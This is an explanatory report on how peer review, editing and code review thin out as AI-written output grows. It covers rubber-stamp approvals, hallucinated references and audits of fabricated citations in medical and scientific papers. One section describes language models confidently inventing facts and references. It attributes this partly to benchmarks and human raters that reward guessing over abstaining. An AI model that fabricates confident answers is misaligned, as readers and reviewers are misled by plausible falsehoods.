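# How human review and editing weaken when organisations adopt AI output to save time

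## What reviewers and editors do, and how a check is lost

A check is a step in which someone or something other than the producer examines a piece of work before it is used. Journals and scientific conferences have people do this through peer review, news organisations and book publishers through editorial oversight, and software teams through code review. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now let people draft papers, articles and software much faster. The people who check this work have not sped up to match, and some organisations have responded by checking less or by having another model do the check.

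### Three kinds of second reader

*Responsibilities in the Submission and Peer-Review Process*, guidance from the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), defines peer review as the critical assessment of a manuscript by experts who usually come from outside the journal's staff. An editor first decides whether a submission deserves review, then picks reviewers, who read it and send back comments and a recommendation. The editor doesn't have to follow the recommendation, is responsible for everything the journal prints, and can reject a paper even after accepting it. ICMJE calls the value of the process "widely debated". Graduate students, postdoctoral researchers and junior professors do much of the reading, nearly always unpaid, as Verma noted in *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?* (2026). When the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence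 (AAAI) received nearly 29,000 papers for its 2026 conference, about twice the previous year's number, it tripled its reviewing committee to 28,000 people.

Editorial oversight is the reading, questioning and correcting that a publisher's staff do before a text is published. According to Tech Worker Handbook's *Understanding the Press*, a news reporter usually sends a first draft to an editor, writes a second from the editor's notes, and often passes the result to a copy editor or fact-checker for a final check. Copy editors look for bad grammar, factual errors and breaks in the story, and LibreTexts' *Sub editing* stresses that they provide a second set of eyes after the writer has revised the text. The handbook of the American broadcaster NPR, as summarised by Poynter (2012), likens good editors to prosecutors who "test, probe and challenge reporters". Reporters who relied on these checks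 used to say "the desk'll catch it", according to North Dakota State University. In breaking news, Poynter advises, an editor may have time for only one thorough read before publishing and may continue editing afterwards.

In code review, developers examine a change to a program that someone else has proposed. The author submits the change as a pull request, and one or more colleagues read the altered lines, comment, and then accept the change, reject it or wait for a revision (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026, *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*). If they accept it, someone adds it to the code, which is called merging. Monperrus (2026), in *The End of Code Review*, traces the formal practice to a 1976 paper on inspections at IBM, which were a heavy procedure with several stages. The modern version is informal and runs inside a software tool, but it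 still takes 10 to 15 per cent of developers' working hours at large organisations, by the figures he cites. Besides fewer defects, teams want shared knowledge of the code, better solutions and a record of why a change happened, according to *Code Review as Decision-Making* (2025).

In all three practices, the second person did not produce the work, has time to read it, and can stop it or advise someone who can. A reader who doesn't have enough time can vouch only for what they notice at a glance. If the reader has no power to stop the work, it can go out despite their objections.

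### Why language models produce fluent falsehoods

A large language model is a program that generates text piece by piece, each time computing a likely continuation of what came before. Its developers train it on billions of pieces of text, according to Verma, and then adjust it using the judgments of people who compare its answers and mark the better ones. This makes it very good at producing plausible text, which is often true. Researchers call plausible but false text a hallucination.

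For *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, a leading openly available model at the time, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. Birthdays, unlike spelling, follow no pattern that a model can learn from examples, so it has nothing to generalise from when a date appears once or never in its training text. Their mathematical analysis implies that if a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a model that has completed only the first stage of training should get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong.

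Later training could in principle teach models to abstain. But most of the tests that developers compete on give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so even a guess with one chance in 365 of being right earns more on average than abstaining. Human raters also encourage guessing, according to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), since they often prefer confident answers to hedged ones. A model that can search the web has less need to guess, though Kalai and colleagues hold that their analysis covers such models too. To a reviewer, a wrong date looks exactly like a right one. A fabricated reference, which cites a work that does not exist, also looks real because it has authors, a year and a journal title in proper form.

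### What effort used to tell a reader

Before language models, a long and well-formed manuscript took weeks of work. People who put in those weeks were somewhat more likely to have taken care over the substance too, so an editor could get weak evidence of that care from a glance.

Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, studied how the complexity of a paper's writing relates to its chance of publication in a peer-reviewed venue. In a set of 2.1 million preprints (papers that authors post online, usually before peer review), they flagged those whose abstracts had statistical signs of model-written text, and they scored complexity by sentence length and syllables per word. Among recent preprints that weren't flagged, more complex writing went with a higher chance of publication, but among flagged preprints it went with a lower chance.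 Reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to ICLR, a machine-learning conference, showed the same reversal.

The study is limited because it detects AI use from abstracts alone, misses authors who heavily rework a model's text, uses publication as a rough measure of quality, and has preprint data only up to June 2024. It also doesn't establish cause, since hurried authors may both rely on models more and do weaker work. That last doubt hardly matters to an editor with many submissions to read, because polished prose is misleading whether or not AI use causes the weaker work. Editors also have more submissions to read. Authors who started using language models went on to post between 36 and 60 per cent more papers, depending on the repository.

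*Making Talk Cheap* (2025) found something similar on an online labour platform. Employers used to get a stronger signal from applicants who put more effort into a written application. Among applications written with the platform's AI tool, more effort went with a weaker signal, though these applications scored higher on average at every level of effort. Software reviewers have lost a related shortcut, which was to read a reliable colleague's changes lightly. One developer told Newman and colleagues that every pull request now needs as much scrutiny as an intern's, because nobody can tell how closely the author looked at the code.

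*The unintended consequences of large language models as a labor-augmenting technology* (Duede, Gross and colleagues, 2026) presents a mathematical model in which researchers who can finish papers faster spend less time refining each one, because they could get more new work done in that time than before. This is a theoretical result about incentives, but if it holds in practice, reviewers receive more papers, and those papers are less refined even though they look more polished. To keep to the old standard, reviewers would then have to read more papers and spend longer on each.

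### Four ways to lose a check

When reading time does not grow to match, an organisation can lose the check in four ways. Invented examples make the differences plain.

An organisation can skip the check. For example, suppose a software team lets any change under fifty lines merge without review. A forty-line change that deletes customers' saved addresses could then be merged without anyone but its author having opened it.

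An organisation that adopts AI output to save time can weaken its review by leaving less time for each item. For example, a copy editor who used to handle six stories in a shift might now get eighteen. She reads the headlines and opening paragraphs as carefully as before, but she misses a wrong casualty figure further down and it is published.

An organisation can also replace the reader with a language model. A small publisher, for example, might stop paying outside readers and run each manuscript through a model that returns a two-page report. The report may well be good, but nobody but the author has read the book.

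Finally, an organisation can keep a required approval step after reviewers have stopped reading the work. Suppose a consulting firm requires a partner to approve every client report. Forty drafts arrive on a Friday, and the partner approves them all without opening any. The firm's log still records a name and time for each approval.

Real organisations mix these. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) follows one AI-enthusiastic software company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that engineers should double their merged pull requests within a year. By April 2026 they had more or less done it. The number of pull requests had grown to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, but the number of reviewers had grown to only 1.5 times. The share of pull requests reviewed by at least one person other than the author fell from 89 to 68 per cent, while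 the share reviewed by an AI tool rose from about 19 to about 84 per cent. Substantive reviews, in which the reviewer writes at least one comment, fell from about 39 to about 21 per cent of pull requests, while approvals without comment held at about half. The company measured success by the number of merged pull requests, which did not reflect these changes in review.

The empty signature is the hardest of the four losses to see from outside, because it leaves the same entry as a real approval, with a name, date and status. A skipped check leaves the reviewer's name blank, a replaced one leaves a bot's name, and a thinned one shows up in shorter reading times and fewer comments. Counting approvals without comments doesn't reliably identify empty signatures, because a careful reader who finds nothing wrong may also write nothing.

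So researchers have to ask the reviewers. Newman and colleagues surveyed 2,590 developers at a large multinational software company in the summer of 2026. Of those who answered the question, 35 per cent said that at least half the time they reviewed less thoroughly than they wanted to, and 15 per cent said that at least half the time a pull request they wanted to review was merged without their review. This suggests that insufficiently thorough reviews are a more common complaint than missed ones, though the response rate was about 9 per cent and people may under-report how often they approve changes without properly checking them.

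*Flow-by-Flow* (2026) describes how review can lose its substance without anyone deciding that it should. Output grows with little effort while reviewing capacity grows slowly, and once volume stays above capacity, the review becomes nominal. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without looking for contrary evidence, makes this shift easier. The reviewer still takes the blame, a position the paper calls a "moral crumple zone", using the researcher Elish's phrase.

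### Loss, or a better check?

Less human review may sometimes be an improvement, because an organisation gains when it replaces a check that caught little with a good automated one. Monperrus argues this for software. He cites an earlier study at Microsoft which concluded that code reviews there "do not find bugs" of the deeper, logical sort. In his view, a person who approves AI-written code because it looks right and passes its tests adds only delay and the appearance of assurance. He would have a second, independent AI agent review routine changes, and keep people for high-risk changes, new architecture and code for which a named human must be legally accountable.

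Monperrus and the people who worry about rubber-stamping therefore agree that approval without real review means little, but they disagree about the remedy. His essay reports no new experiment. Its most striking capability figure is that AI agents resolve more than 80 per cent of tasks on a benchmark called SWE-bench. Those tasks are issues that someone has already reported, whereas a reviewer has to notice unreported faults.

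Other evidence does favour him. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 78 per cent of respondents said AI had improved the quality of their reviews and 4 per cent said it had made them worse. AAAI added one AI review to the human reviews of each of 22,977 papers, and Verma reports that people who answered its survey preferred the AI reviews on technical accuracy. *Can AI Review Improve Paper Drafting?* (2026), a study of 20 computer-architecture submissions, found that AI review reproduced most of the human reviewers' comments, especially the severe ones, but also raised many false alarms. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the share of pull requests that undo an earlier change fell slightly, whereas it should have risen if much more bad code was getting through.

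A sudden collapse in quality therefore looks unlikely, at least at that company. Slower damage is still possible, because counts of undone changes miss many defects and outages, and reviewers who rate their own reviews cannot count what they missed. Much also depends on which model does the reviewing. Verma had six OpenAI models review 137 papers from a conference that accepted fewer than a quarter of submissions. Four models accepted nearly all the papers, and the other two accepted about two-thirds.

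Someone has to count escaped errors, those that pass every check and reach readers or users, to tell a needless check from a lost one. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) recommends that, before dropping review for a kind of task, an organisation audit roughly 3/*q* items of that kind and find them all clean, where *q* is the error rate below which skipping review is acceptable. If one bad item in a hundred is tolerable, that means 300 clean audits. The figure fits simple probability, because if the true error rate were *q*, the chance that *n* audits all came up clean would be (1 − *q*)ⁿ, which is about 5 per cent when *n* = 3/*q*.

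In the same paper's experiment with client briefs, all 20 reviews that looked up a line exposing the wrong figure corrected it, and all 16 errors that escaped came from reviews that never looked up such a line. The numbers are small, but they suggest that a log of what the reviewer opened would be better evidence of a real check than the approval itself. Planting known errors is a quicker but less reliable way to measure a checker, whether human or machine. Reviews in *Counting the Bandages* caught 89 per cent of planted figures that belonged to another company but 44 to 67 per cent of other kinds, so a tester who plants the easy kind will overestimate the checker.

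An error count also leaves out the other things teams want from review. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 62 per cent agreed that their review exchanges with authors now feel less like mentoring, and 19 per cent disagreed. Even if an AI reviewer caught every defect, that alone would not help a second person on the team understand the code.

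## Deciding which work a person will read

When more work arrives than reviewers can read closely, someone has to decide which items get a person's time and how much of it. Avoiding the decision doesn't help, because reviewers will then skim or skip whatever doesn't fit into their day. A short formula makes the options easier to compare:

escaped errors = *N* × *p* × (1 − *c* × *d*)

*N* is the number of items and *p* is the share of them that contain an error. Human review coverage, *c*, is the share of items that at least one person other than the author has reviewed, and *d* is the chance that a reviewer finds the error in a faulty item. The product *cd* is the chance that someone reviews a faulty item and finds the error. The formula assumes that each faulty item has one error, that errors are equally common in reviewed and unreviewed items, and that people correct every error reviewers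 find.

### How the error rate can fall while errors multiply

A hypothetical firm sends out 1,000 reports a month, of which 5 per cent contain an error. Reviewers read 90 per cent of the reports and find 60 per cent of the errors in those they read. They catch 27 of the 50 errors, and 23 remain.

The firm then adopts AI and produces 3,000 reports a month with the same reviewers. The share they read drops to 70 per cent, much as it did at the software company that set out to double its output. They now read 2,100 reports instead of 900, so each report gets less than half the time it used to, and they find only 40 per cent of the errors in the reports they read. In total, 108 of the 150 errors are missed.

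AI may also make the reports more accurate. If it halves the share of reports with an error, to 2.5 per cent, 54 wrong reports still reach clients each month. The share of reports that reach clients with an error falls from 2.3 per cent to 1.8 per cent. A manager who watches only that rate will conclude that the new arrangement works better, although the number of wrong reports reaching clients has more than doubled. The review log also looks better, because reviewers catch 21 errors a month instead of 27.

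The manager is partly right, because any one client is now less likely to receive a wrong report, and the error rate is the right measure for that client. The total number of errors matters more where harm accumulates, for instance where each error means a correction, an outage or a false claim that later authors repeat. Reviewers would have to catch 52 of the 75 errors to bring the total back to 23. Even if they read every report, they would need to find nearly seven errors in ten, a higher share than they caught when they had a third as much work.

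The firm could also use its reviewing hours differently. The table below continues the invented example, with 3,000 reports and the error rate back at 5 per cent. Total reviewing hours stay fixed unless the firm hires. A careful reading takes 50 per cent longer than a reading did before AI and finds 70 per cent of errors. The 600 riskiest reports contain 90 of the 150 errors.

| What the firm does | Errors that escape | What it costs |
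|---|---|---|
| Skims 2,100 reports | 108 | Clients receive reports that someone has reviewed but hardly read |
| Cuts intake to 1,000 by a limit or a fee | 23 | About 1,900 sound reports never go out |
| Triples the number of reviewers | 69, or 83 if reviewers on average find only half the errors | Wages, or volunteers' time |
| Reads the 600 riskiest reports carefully | 87 | Nobody reads the other 2,400 |
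| Does the same, but half the risky reports carry a "routine" label | 110 | Nobody notices that the sorting has failed |
| Reads 600 reports carefully, chosen at random | 129 | Most errors escape, though the firm learns its error rate |

### Limiting what comes in

arXiv, the largest site for preprints, chose to limit intake. Its moderators are volunteer specialists who check whether a submission is scholarly, of interest to researchers and in the right category. They don't review it as a journal would. Even so, someone has to look at each one. Xataka, a Spanish technology site, recalls an example from Ralph Wijers, an astronomer who helped to run arXiv's editorial side: a four-page paper with fifty subsections, some without a line of text. A moderator can reject such a paper at a glance, but only after opening it.

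*Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) reports arXiv's own figures, which show 9,869 submissions in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. Monthly submissions therefore doubled in eight years and nearly doubled again in the next two. The September 2026 submissions also generated almost 9,000 support tickets. Xataka puts the number of moderators at between 150 and 300, so if they shared the work evenly, each would have had about 135 to 270 submissions to review that month. Software projects face the same pressure. Phoronix's *The Linux 7.4 Merge Window Is Easily The Largest In Kernel History* counted 19,671 changes to the core of the Linux operating system in one intake period, where 14,000 or fewer had been typical.

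The growth is uneven. arXiv's artificial-intelligence section grew more than sixfold in two years, according to The Insider, a Russian news outlet. The newsletter writer paulgp found that growth in economics papers had sped up far less than talk of a deluge implies, and that machine-learning papers had grown by 18 per cent a year both before and after 2024. That steady rate is hard to reconcile with the sixfold rise, unless much of the growth went into a neighbouring category or came after the data ended. A site-wide limit also restricts people in fields where moderators may have been keeping up.

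Since 1 October 2026, each person may upload no more than two new papers to arXiv per calendar month. An older limit, which The Insider dates to 2024, allows no more than three under consideration at once. Moderators could already restrict people who submitted unusually often, at their discretion. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, told Gault (2026) that a fairly small proportion of authors were sending many poor papers and taking up a disproportionate amount of moderators' time, while good papers could wait days or weeks. The Insider reports that the new limit also counts rejected papers, because they take up moderators' time too. An author who uploads two careless papers early in the month therefore can't submit a good one until the next month.

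A joint paper counts only against the person who uploads it. Large collaborations can therefore get round the limit by taking turns, as the blogger telescoper (2026) pointed out, but a prolific author working alone can't, however good the papers are. A limit on each person also doesn't cap the total. In October, the first month under the new rule, arXiv received 42,152 submissions, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). That was another record, about 4 per cent above September. The number might have been higher without the rule, and moderators may have benefited if fewer of the papers came from the heaviest submitters. But the rule has not brought *N* down, and Boboris calls it a stopgap while arXiv improves its tools and procedures.

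Other limits depend on who the author is. Until January 2026, a first-time submitter to arXiv needed only an email address at a recognised academic or research institution. Library Learning Space (2026) reports that newcomers now need an endorsement from an established arXiv author in their field, though people who have already posted in the same section are exempt. This should stop many fraudulent accounts, but it also makes submission harder for honest newcomers who don't know an established author, and it doesn't stop established authors who start submitting careless work.

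arXiv has also moved part of the checking elsewhere. Since 31 October 2025 its computer-science section has accepted surveys and position papers only with proof that a journal or conference has already accepted them after peer review, according to Singh (2025). That saves moderators' time by relying on reviewers at journals and conferences, who have their own queues. Semafor's *AI-generated papers flood submissions to scientific journals* (2026) mentions one journal whose submissions had risen 42 per cent since ChatGPT's launch while the writing got worse. If every venue sends authors to another venue first, the same few people end up doing the reading, and a newcomer with a good survey waits much longer to be read at all.

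Language also limits which papers a person can review. Physics Today reported that arXiv decided to require an English version of every submission partly because moderators can't judge papers in languages they can't read. Within weeks, the site received more than 45 comments opposing the rule, which its administrators described as record pushback. The reason for the rule is sound, but it creates extra work for authors who write in other languages.

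### Adding reviewers and charging authors

The AAAI conference took in the extra submissions and enlarged its committee. As the previous section noted, the committee tripled to 28,000 members while submissions roughly doubled, so the number of papers per member fell by about a third. A simple first check also reduced the reviewers' work. By Verma's figures, the organisers removed about a fifth of submissions for breaking the rules, for example by naming their authors or running over length, before any reviewer judged the science. Each remaining paper received at least two human reviews besides the AI one.

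So recruitment can keep coverage up even when submissions double. Its effect on *d* is less certain. If a committee triples in a year, at least two-thirds of its members did not serve the year before. Many may have reviewed elsewhere, and Verma doesn't measure whether human reviews got worse, but an organiser can't assume that 28,000 people read as well as the previous year's 9,000 or so. In the table, tripling the reviewers restores the old rate of escaped errors per report, but the total rises from 23 to 69 because there are three times as many reports. If the new reviewers lower the average chance of finding an error to a half, 83 escape.

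Smaller organisations have fewer people to review work. engrXiv, a preprint site for engineering, began to receive papers that were coherent enough to pass a quick look, so its moderators became stricter and declined roughly half of submissions. It planned to recruit more volunteers in 2026 and develop tools for them, according to engrXiv's *wrap of 2025* (2025). Until those volunteers arrive, the existing ones have to read more papers more closely.

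The 29,000 AAAI submissions had 75,000 different authors, some of whom might serve as further reviewers. The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) already requires authors to help with reviewing. Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues explain the rules in *What's New in ICML 2026 Peer Review*. For each paper, authors must nominate a qualified person to review for the conference, and anyone who submits four or more papers must review or help to run the conference, with some exceptions. Reviewers who neglect the job may have all their papers rejected without review, and the best quarter of reviewers attend free.

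This charge has an advantage over money, because more submissions automatically bring in more reviewing time. But people who review under threat have a reason to do just enough to avoid the penalty, and a short, bland review written in ten minutes raises *c* as much as a careful one. The free registration is presumably meant to counter this, but the organisers then have to spend time judging which reviews are good.

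A monetary fee would be simpler to run, and it would discourage people from sending in dozens of papers in the hope that one gets through. But a flat fee of, say, 100 dollars is trivial for a well-funded laboratory and an obstacle for a doctoral student without a grant, and the ability to pay is at best loosely connected with careful work. The organisation can waive the fee for people who can't afford it, but then someone has to check their claims. An organisation that depends on fees also has a reason to accept more submissions than its reviewers can read. A deposit that authors get back unless reviewers find the work plainly careless would avoid some of these problems, but it would lead to disputes over what counts as careless.

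Penalties work like a fee charged to only some authors. arXiv now bans people for a year if their papers contain invented references or similar signs that nobody checked the text. ICML may reject every paper by every author of an offending submission, including co-authors who knew nothing about the offence. Agarwal and colleagues intend this to make the heads of research groups more careful about which papers they put their names on. It probably will, but a student may have an honest paper rejected because a senior co-author also put their name on somebody else's offending paper.

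### Sorting, sampling and approving unread

Sorting is meant to direct people to the work where they are most useful, since they will not read everything equally. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, says he can no longer look through all the new papers each day without AI tools to pick out the most valuable, according to RMF24's *Upadek cennego archiwum. Naukowcy tracą kontrolę na rzecz AI?*. The same report describes Hexagon, a site that collects AI-generated "pre-preprints" which mathematicians have yet to verify and understand. Readers of a separate site like this at least know that the work may be unchecked, but the approach depends on authors being willing to put their papers there.

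In the table, carefully reading the 600 riskiest reports leaves 87 errors uncaught, compared with 108 for skimming. That gain depends on accurate risk labels. Suppose the people who write the reports also label them, and they mark half of the risky ones "routine". The reviewers read the 300 correctly marked reports and use the remaining time to read 300 others chosen at random. About 110 errors then go uncaught, so skimming would have been slightly better.

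An author who wants quick approval has a reason to choose the milder label, and an author who failed to see a problem will choose it too. The firm most needs a second person to catch the problems the author missed, so it is safer to sort by facts that the author can't easily change. A software team might send every change to its payment system to a senior reviewer, whatever the author says about it. Potential harm matters as well as the likelihood of error. The formula counts a misspelt name and a wrong drug dose as one error each, but work that could do serious harm deserves a reader even when it is rarely wrong.

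At ICML, authors with several submissions rank their own papers, and the organisers flag any paper whose reviewer scores differ greatly from its place in the ranking, so that a senior committee member can look more closely. Authors can't rank all their papers highly, because moving one up moves another down. However, they can still get the order wrong, and the method can't be used for people who submit only one paper, as many newcomers do.

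Random sampling is a poor way to catch errors. In the example, careful readers of 600 randomly chosen reports find only 21 of the 150 errors, half as many as they would find by skimming 2,100. The purpose of a sample is to measure the work that nobody otherwise reads. If reviewers carefully read 300 of the 2,400 reports classed as routine, they should find about five errors. Finding fifteen would strongly suggest that the sorting had gone wrong. But reading those 300 would take half the team's hours, so a firm under pressure is likely to shrink the sample until it can no longer detect much. Authors also shouldn't know in advance which reports will be sampled, or they may take care only over those.

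Automatically approving a whole class of work sets *c* to zero for that class, so every error in it escapes unless a tool catches it. This is reasonable where errors are rare and easy to undo, such as spelling corrections on an internal web page. But authors can exploit the rule once they learn where the boundary lies. If a team lets changes of fewer than fifty lines through unread, a developer in a hurry can split a 200-line change into five of forty lines, and an AI tool can do this in seconds. Researchers already divide one study into several thin papers, a practice that both arXiv and ICML say AI has made worse. ICML requires authors to cite and discuss their own related submissions, so that reviewers can see how little each one adds. A software team could likewise add up an author's changes to the same part of the program over a week and apply the fifty-line limit to the total.

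## Verifying that cited sources exist

A program can look up every reference in every submission, which no team of volunteers has time to do, and people can then concentrate on the doubtful ones. But the program only establishes that a source exists, so someone still has to open it and check whether it supports the sentence that cites it.

### From a reference list to an opened source

The program first extracts each reference from the document and splits it into authors, title, year, journal and identifier. An identifier is a code unique to one publication. The most common is the DOI (digital object identifier), which publishers register. Many medical papers also have a number in PubMed, the US government's index of medical research. Extraction often goes wrong because PDFs break titles across lines and columns, and an incomplete title may match nothing.

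Next, the program searches several databases for each reference, since none of them covers everything. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, did this for 111 million references. Their first search left about 5 per cent unmatched, mostly because the reference pointed to something other than an academic work or the program had misread the title. After they removed the non-academic items and extracted the remaining titles again, 1.54 per cent were still unmatched, and they searched for those in Google Scholar.

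A reference that still can't be found may contain a mistake or be invented. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026) classifies a DOI that leads nowhere as a broken link, a title that partly resembles a real one as garbled text, and a title that resembles nothing as a probable invention. But models often build false references out of real parts. Nature (2026) reports that the computer scientist Guillaume Cabanac found one whose title resembled that of a 2021 preprint of his, but it named *Nature* as the journal and its DOI did not lead to the preprint. A wrong DOI proves little by itself. *MuninAI* (2026) cites a study of 931 papers which found that models get the DOI wrong more often than any other detail, even when the paper is real.

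People therefore have to settle the doubtful cases. In research on computing education, *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) started with 464 suspicious references and, after a deliberately cautious check by hand, confirmed 30 as invented. Chatbots are a poor substitute for this work. When *GhostCite* (2026) tested language models as judges of whether a reference was valid, they were right 38 per cent of the time on average, which is worse than a coin toss. Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, had more success with a small program that uses only the wording of a reference. Given one real and one invented reference, it rates the invented one as more suspicious between 83 and 88 per cent of the time. The program can help people choose which references to look up first, but it can't replace the lookup.

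Badalova and Mayr (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, tested five publicly available verification tools on 104 references they had already checked by hand. They had found faults in 33 of them, such as a wrong title, the wrong authors or a DOI that did not resolve.

| Program | Faulty references caught (of 33) | Sound references wrongly flagged (of 71) |
|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 32 | 36 |
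| CheckIfExist | 31 | 34 |
| Hallucinator | 29 | 28 |
| HalRef | 24 | 53 |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 | 20 |

RefChecker missed only one faulty reference but flagged half the sound ones. At that rate, a paper with 50 sound references would produce about 25 false alarms, and a reviewer who has to clear that many in paper after paper will soon stop checking them. The test was small, and one document contained 26 of the 33 faults, so the exact figures may not hold for other papers.

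The last two steps are opening the source and comparing it with the claim. A real paper may report the opposite of what the author says, or describe mice where the author writes about patients. Zhao and colleagues regard this kind of error as more common than invented references and much harder to detect, because no index lists which claims a paper supports. A program can fetch the paper and suggest a passage, but a person who knows the subject should read it, at least for the references the conclusion depends on.

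### The *Lancet* audit

Maxim Topaz, who studies medical AI at Columbia University, began counting invented references after he nearly published one. In *AI催生生物医学科研危机？* (林, 2026), he says he used a chatbot to polish a commentary and checked its references over several rounds, but the journal's editor queried one that turned out not to exist.

He and four colleagues published their audit as a letter in *The Lancet* in May 2026. It covers 2.47 million papers that appeared between January 2023 and mid-February 2026 in the open-access part of PubMed Central, the US government's archive of biomedical articles. HealthDay's *Audit Study Reveals Fabricated References Used in Number of Medical Papers* (2026) reports that those papers contain 125.6 million references, and that the team checked the 97.1 million with a PubMed number. Their program fetched the official record for each number and compared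 it with the details in the citing paper. If the two disagreed, it searched four databases for the cited work. The team counted the reference as fabricated if the work was in none of them, and as an error otherwise, according to CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026). They found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers.

Topaz told 林 that false alarms were the hardest technical problem. A program that wrongly flagged one reference in a thousand would have produced about 97,000 false alarms, more than twenty times the number of real finds. The team therefore added several filters, including a language model. People then checked a sample of the program's finds and confirmed about 91 per cent of them. If that rate applies to the whole count, about 3,700 of the 4,046 finds are real fabrications.

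In 2023, one paper in 2,828 had at least one fabricated reference. For 2025 the figure was one in 458, and among papers published between January and mid-February 2026 it was one in 277, about ten times the 2023 share. Many accounts, including the one in Fortune (2026), report a rise of more than 12-fold. Both figures are correct, but the larger one is based on the number of fabricated references rather than the number of affected papers. There were about 4 fabricated references per 10,000 papers in 2023 and 51.3 in the last quarter of 2025. The rate then reached 56.9 in early 2026, about 14 times the 2023 level. References rose faster than affected papers because the average affected paper had about 1.1 fabricated references in 2023 and about 1.6 in early 2026.

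The audit doesn't show that language models wrote all of these references. Paper mills, businesses that sell fraudulent manuscripts, also invent sources, and *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025* (Tay, 2025) traces one non-existent work to papers dated 2019 and 2021, before ChatGPT. But the rate was flat through 2023 and climbed steeply from mid-2024. Chatbots were already popular in early 2023, and Topaz's team attribute the delay to the 100 to 200 days between submission and publication, which seems too short to explain all of it. Zhao and colleagues, who found the same turning point, suggest that it came with later tools that search the web and compile references. They also found more unmatched references in papers whose abstracts had stronger signs of model-written text.

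When Topaz's team checked, publishers had taken no action on 98.4 per cent of the papers with fake citations, according to Columbia Nursing's *Nearly 3,000 peer-reviewed medical papers have fake citations* (2026). That leaves about 45 papers that had received a correction, a retraction or some other notice. Many of the others were less than a year old and their publishers may not have known about the fake citations, so the lack of action may be due more to people rarely noticing them than to journals acting slowly.

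Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) includes two criticisms of the analysis. Ella Flemyng of Cochrane, which produces systematic reviews of medical evidence, said the letter presenting the analysis left out considerable detail about its methods. Mohammad Hosseini, who studies research integrity at Northwestern University, called the analysis "simplistic" because it doesn't separate references that support a paper's conclusions from less important ones. He thinks inaccurate or biased AI-generated citations to real work are the bigger problem.

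Hosseini is right that the count of 4,046 does not measure harm. One invented reference in an introduction may do the reader little harm, but a paper on urinary surgery lost most of its support when 18 of 30 checked references turned out to be invented. Topaz's team now plans to ask experts how badly each of several hundred invented references damages the paper it appears in. Until then, the count is better evidence of how poorly references are checked than of how much harm they do. Anyone who had tried to open one of these sources would have noticed that it wasn't there, so each one in print means that no author, reviewer or editor tried, or that nobody acted on the result.

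### Why the audits disagree

Zhao and colleagues, from Cornell, UCLA, Berkeley and Tsinghua, estimate that 146,932 hallucinated references entered the preprint sites arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN, and PubMed Central, in 2025. Before language models spread, a fairly steady share of references failed to match because of misprints and gaps in the databases. The researchers treated that share as a baseline and counted only the excess above it, rather than identifying individual fakes. By August 2025 the excess was 0.21 per cent of references on bioRxiv, 0.27 per cent in PubMed Central, 0.39 per cent on arXiv and 1.91 per cent on SSRN, which covers social science and law. The annual total assumes that the trend continued to December.

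Both teams studied PubMed Central, so their results for it should be comparable. Papers in Zhao and colleagues' sample have about 51 references each, so an excess of 0.27 per cent means roughly 1,400 hallucinated references per 10,000 papers. Topaz's team found 51 per 10,000 papers a few months later, about one twenty-seventh as many.

Much of the gap probably comes from the references that Topaz's team excluded. A reader commenting on Retraction Watch's report argued that the publisher or the archive adds most PubMed numbers by matching the reference to a known paper. If so, an invented paper would usually have no number, and the audit would never check it. Topaz himself called the results "conservative underestimates", as Rock-Torcivia (2026) notes in *Analyses find thousands of scientific papers with AI-generated errors*.

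The larger estimate could be wrong in either direction. If authors now cite more very recent or obscure work that the databases haven't indexed, the excess would grow even if nobody invented references. But Zhao and colleagues accept a title as real if Google Scholar shows that several papers cite it, so their count misses invented references that other authors have copied. They consider their figure a lower bound. The true rate in biomedicine is probably well above the one in *The Lancet*, but an editor can't act on an excess, because it doesn't identify which references are false.

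In October 2026 Topaz's team published a second audit, in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS), of 500,000 papers in physics, chemistry, materials science, engineering and computing. The team checked 21.6 million references with a DOI and classed 1,135 of them, in 619 papers, as fabricated, according to Business News This Week's *Fake references are not only a medical problem* (2026). Two experts examined 400 of the flagged references and confirmed 85.8 per cent. The share of affected papers rose from one in 1,600 in 2023 to one in 435 in early 2026. It started higher than in medicine but rose more slowly. Just 27 papers contained more than a third of the fabricated references.

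That concentration seems to conflict with Zhao and colleagues, who reject the idea that a few bad papers cause the problem. Most of the conflict disappears when affected papers are counted instead of false references. In all three audits, the typical affected paper has only a few false references among many real ones, but a small group of very bad papers can still add a lot to the total. An editor needs to find both kinds, and the ordinary-looking paper with one false reference is harder to spot.

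### What reviewers and co-authors missed

The PNAS study found only 11.1 affected papers per 10,000 in computer science, but it checked only references with a DOI. Machine-learning researchers mostly cite preprints and conference papers, which often lack one. GPTZero, a company that sells AI-detection software, scanned 4,841 papers accepted by the NeurIPS conference in 2025. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) analyses the 100 probably invented references that GPTZero found in 53 of those papers, a rate of about 110 papers per 10,000. Three to five reviewers had examined each paper. GPTZero has a commercial interest in finding such cases, though its staff checked every one by hand.

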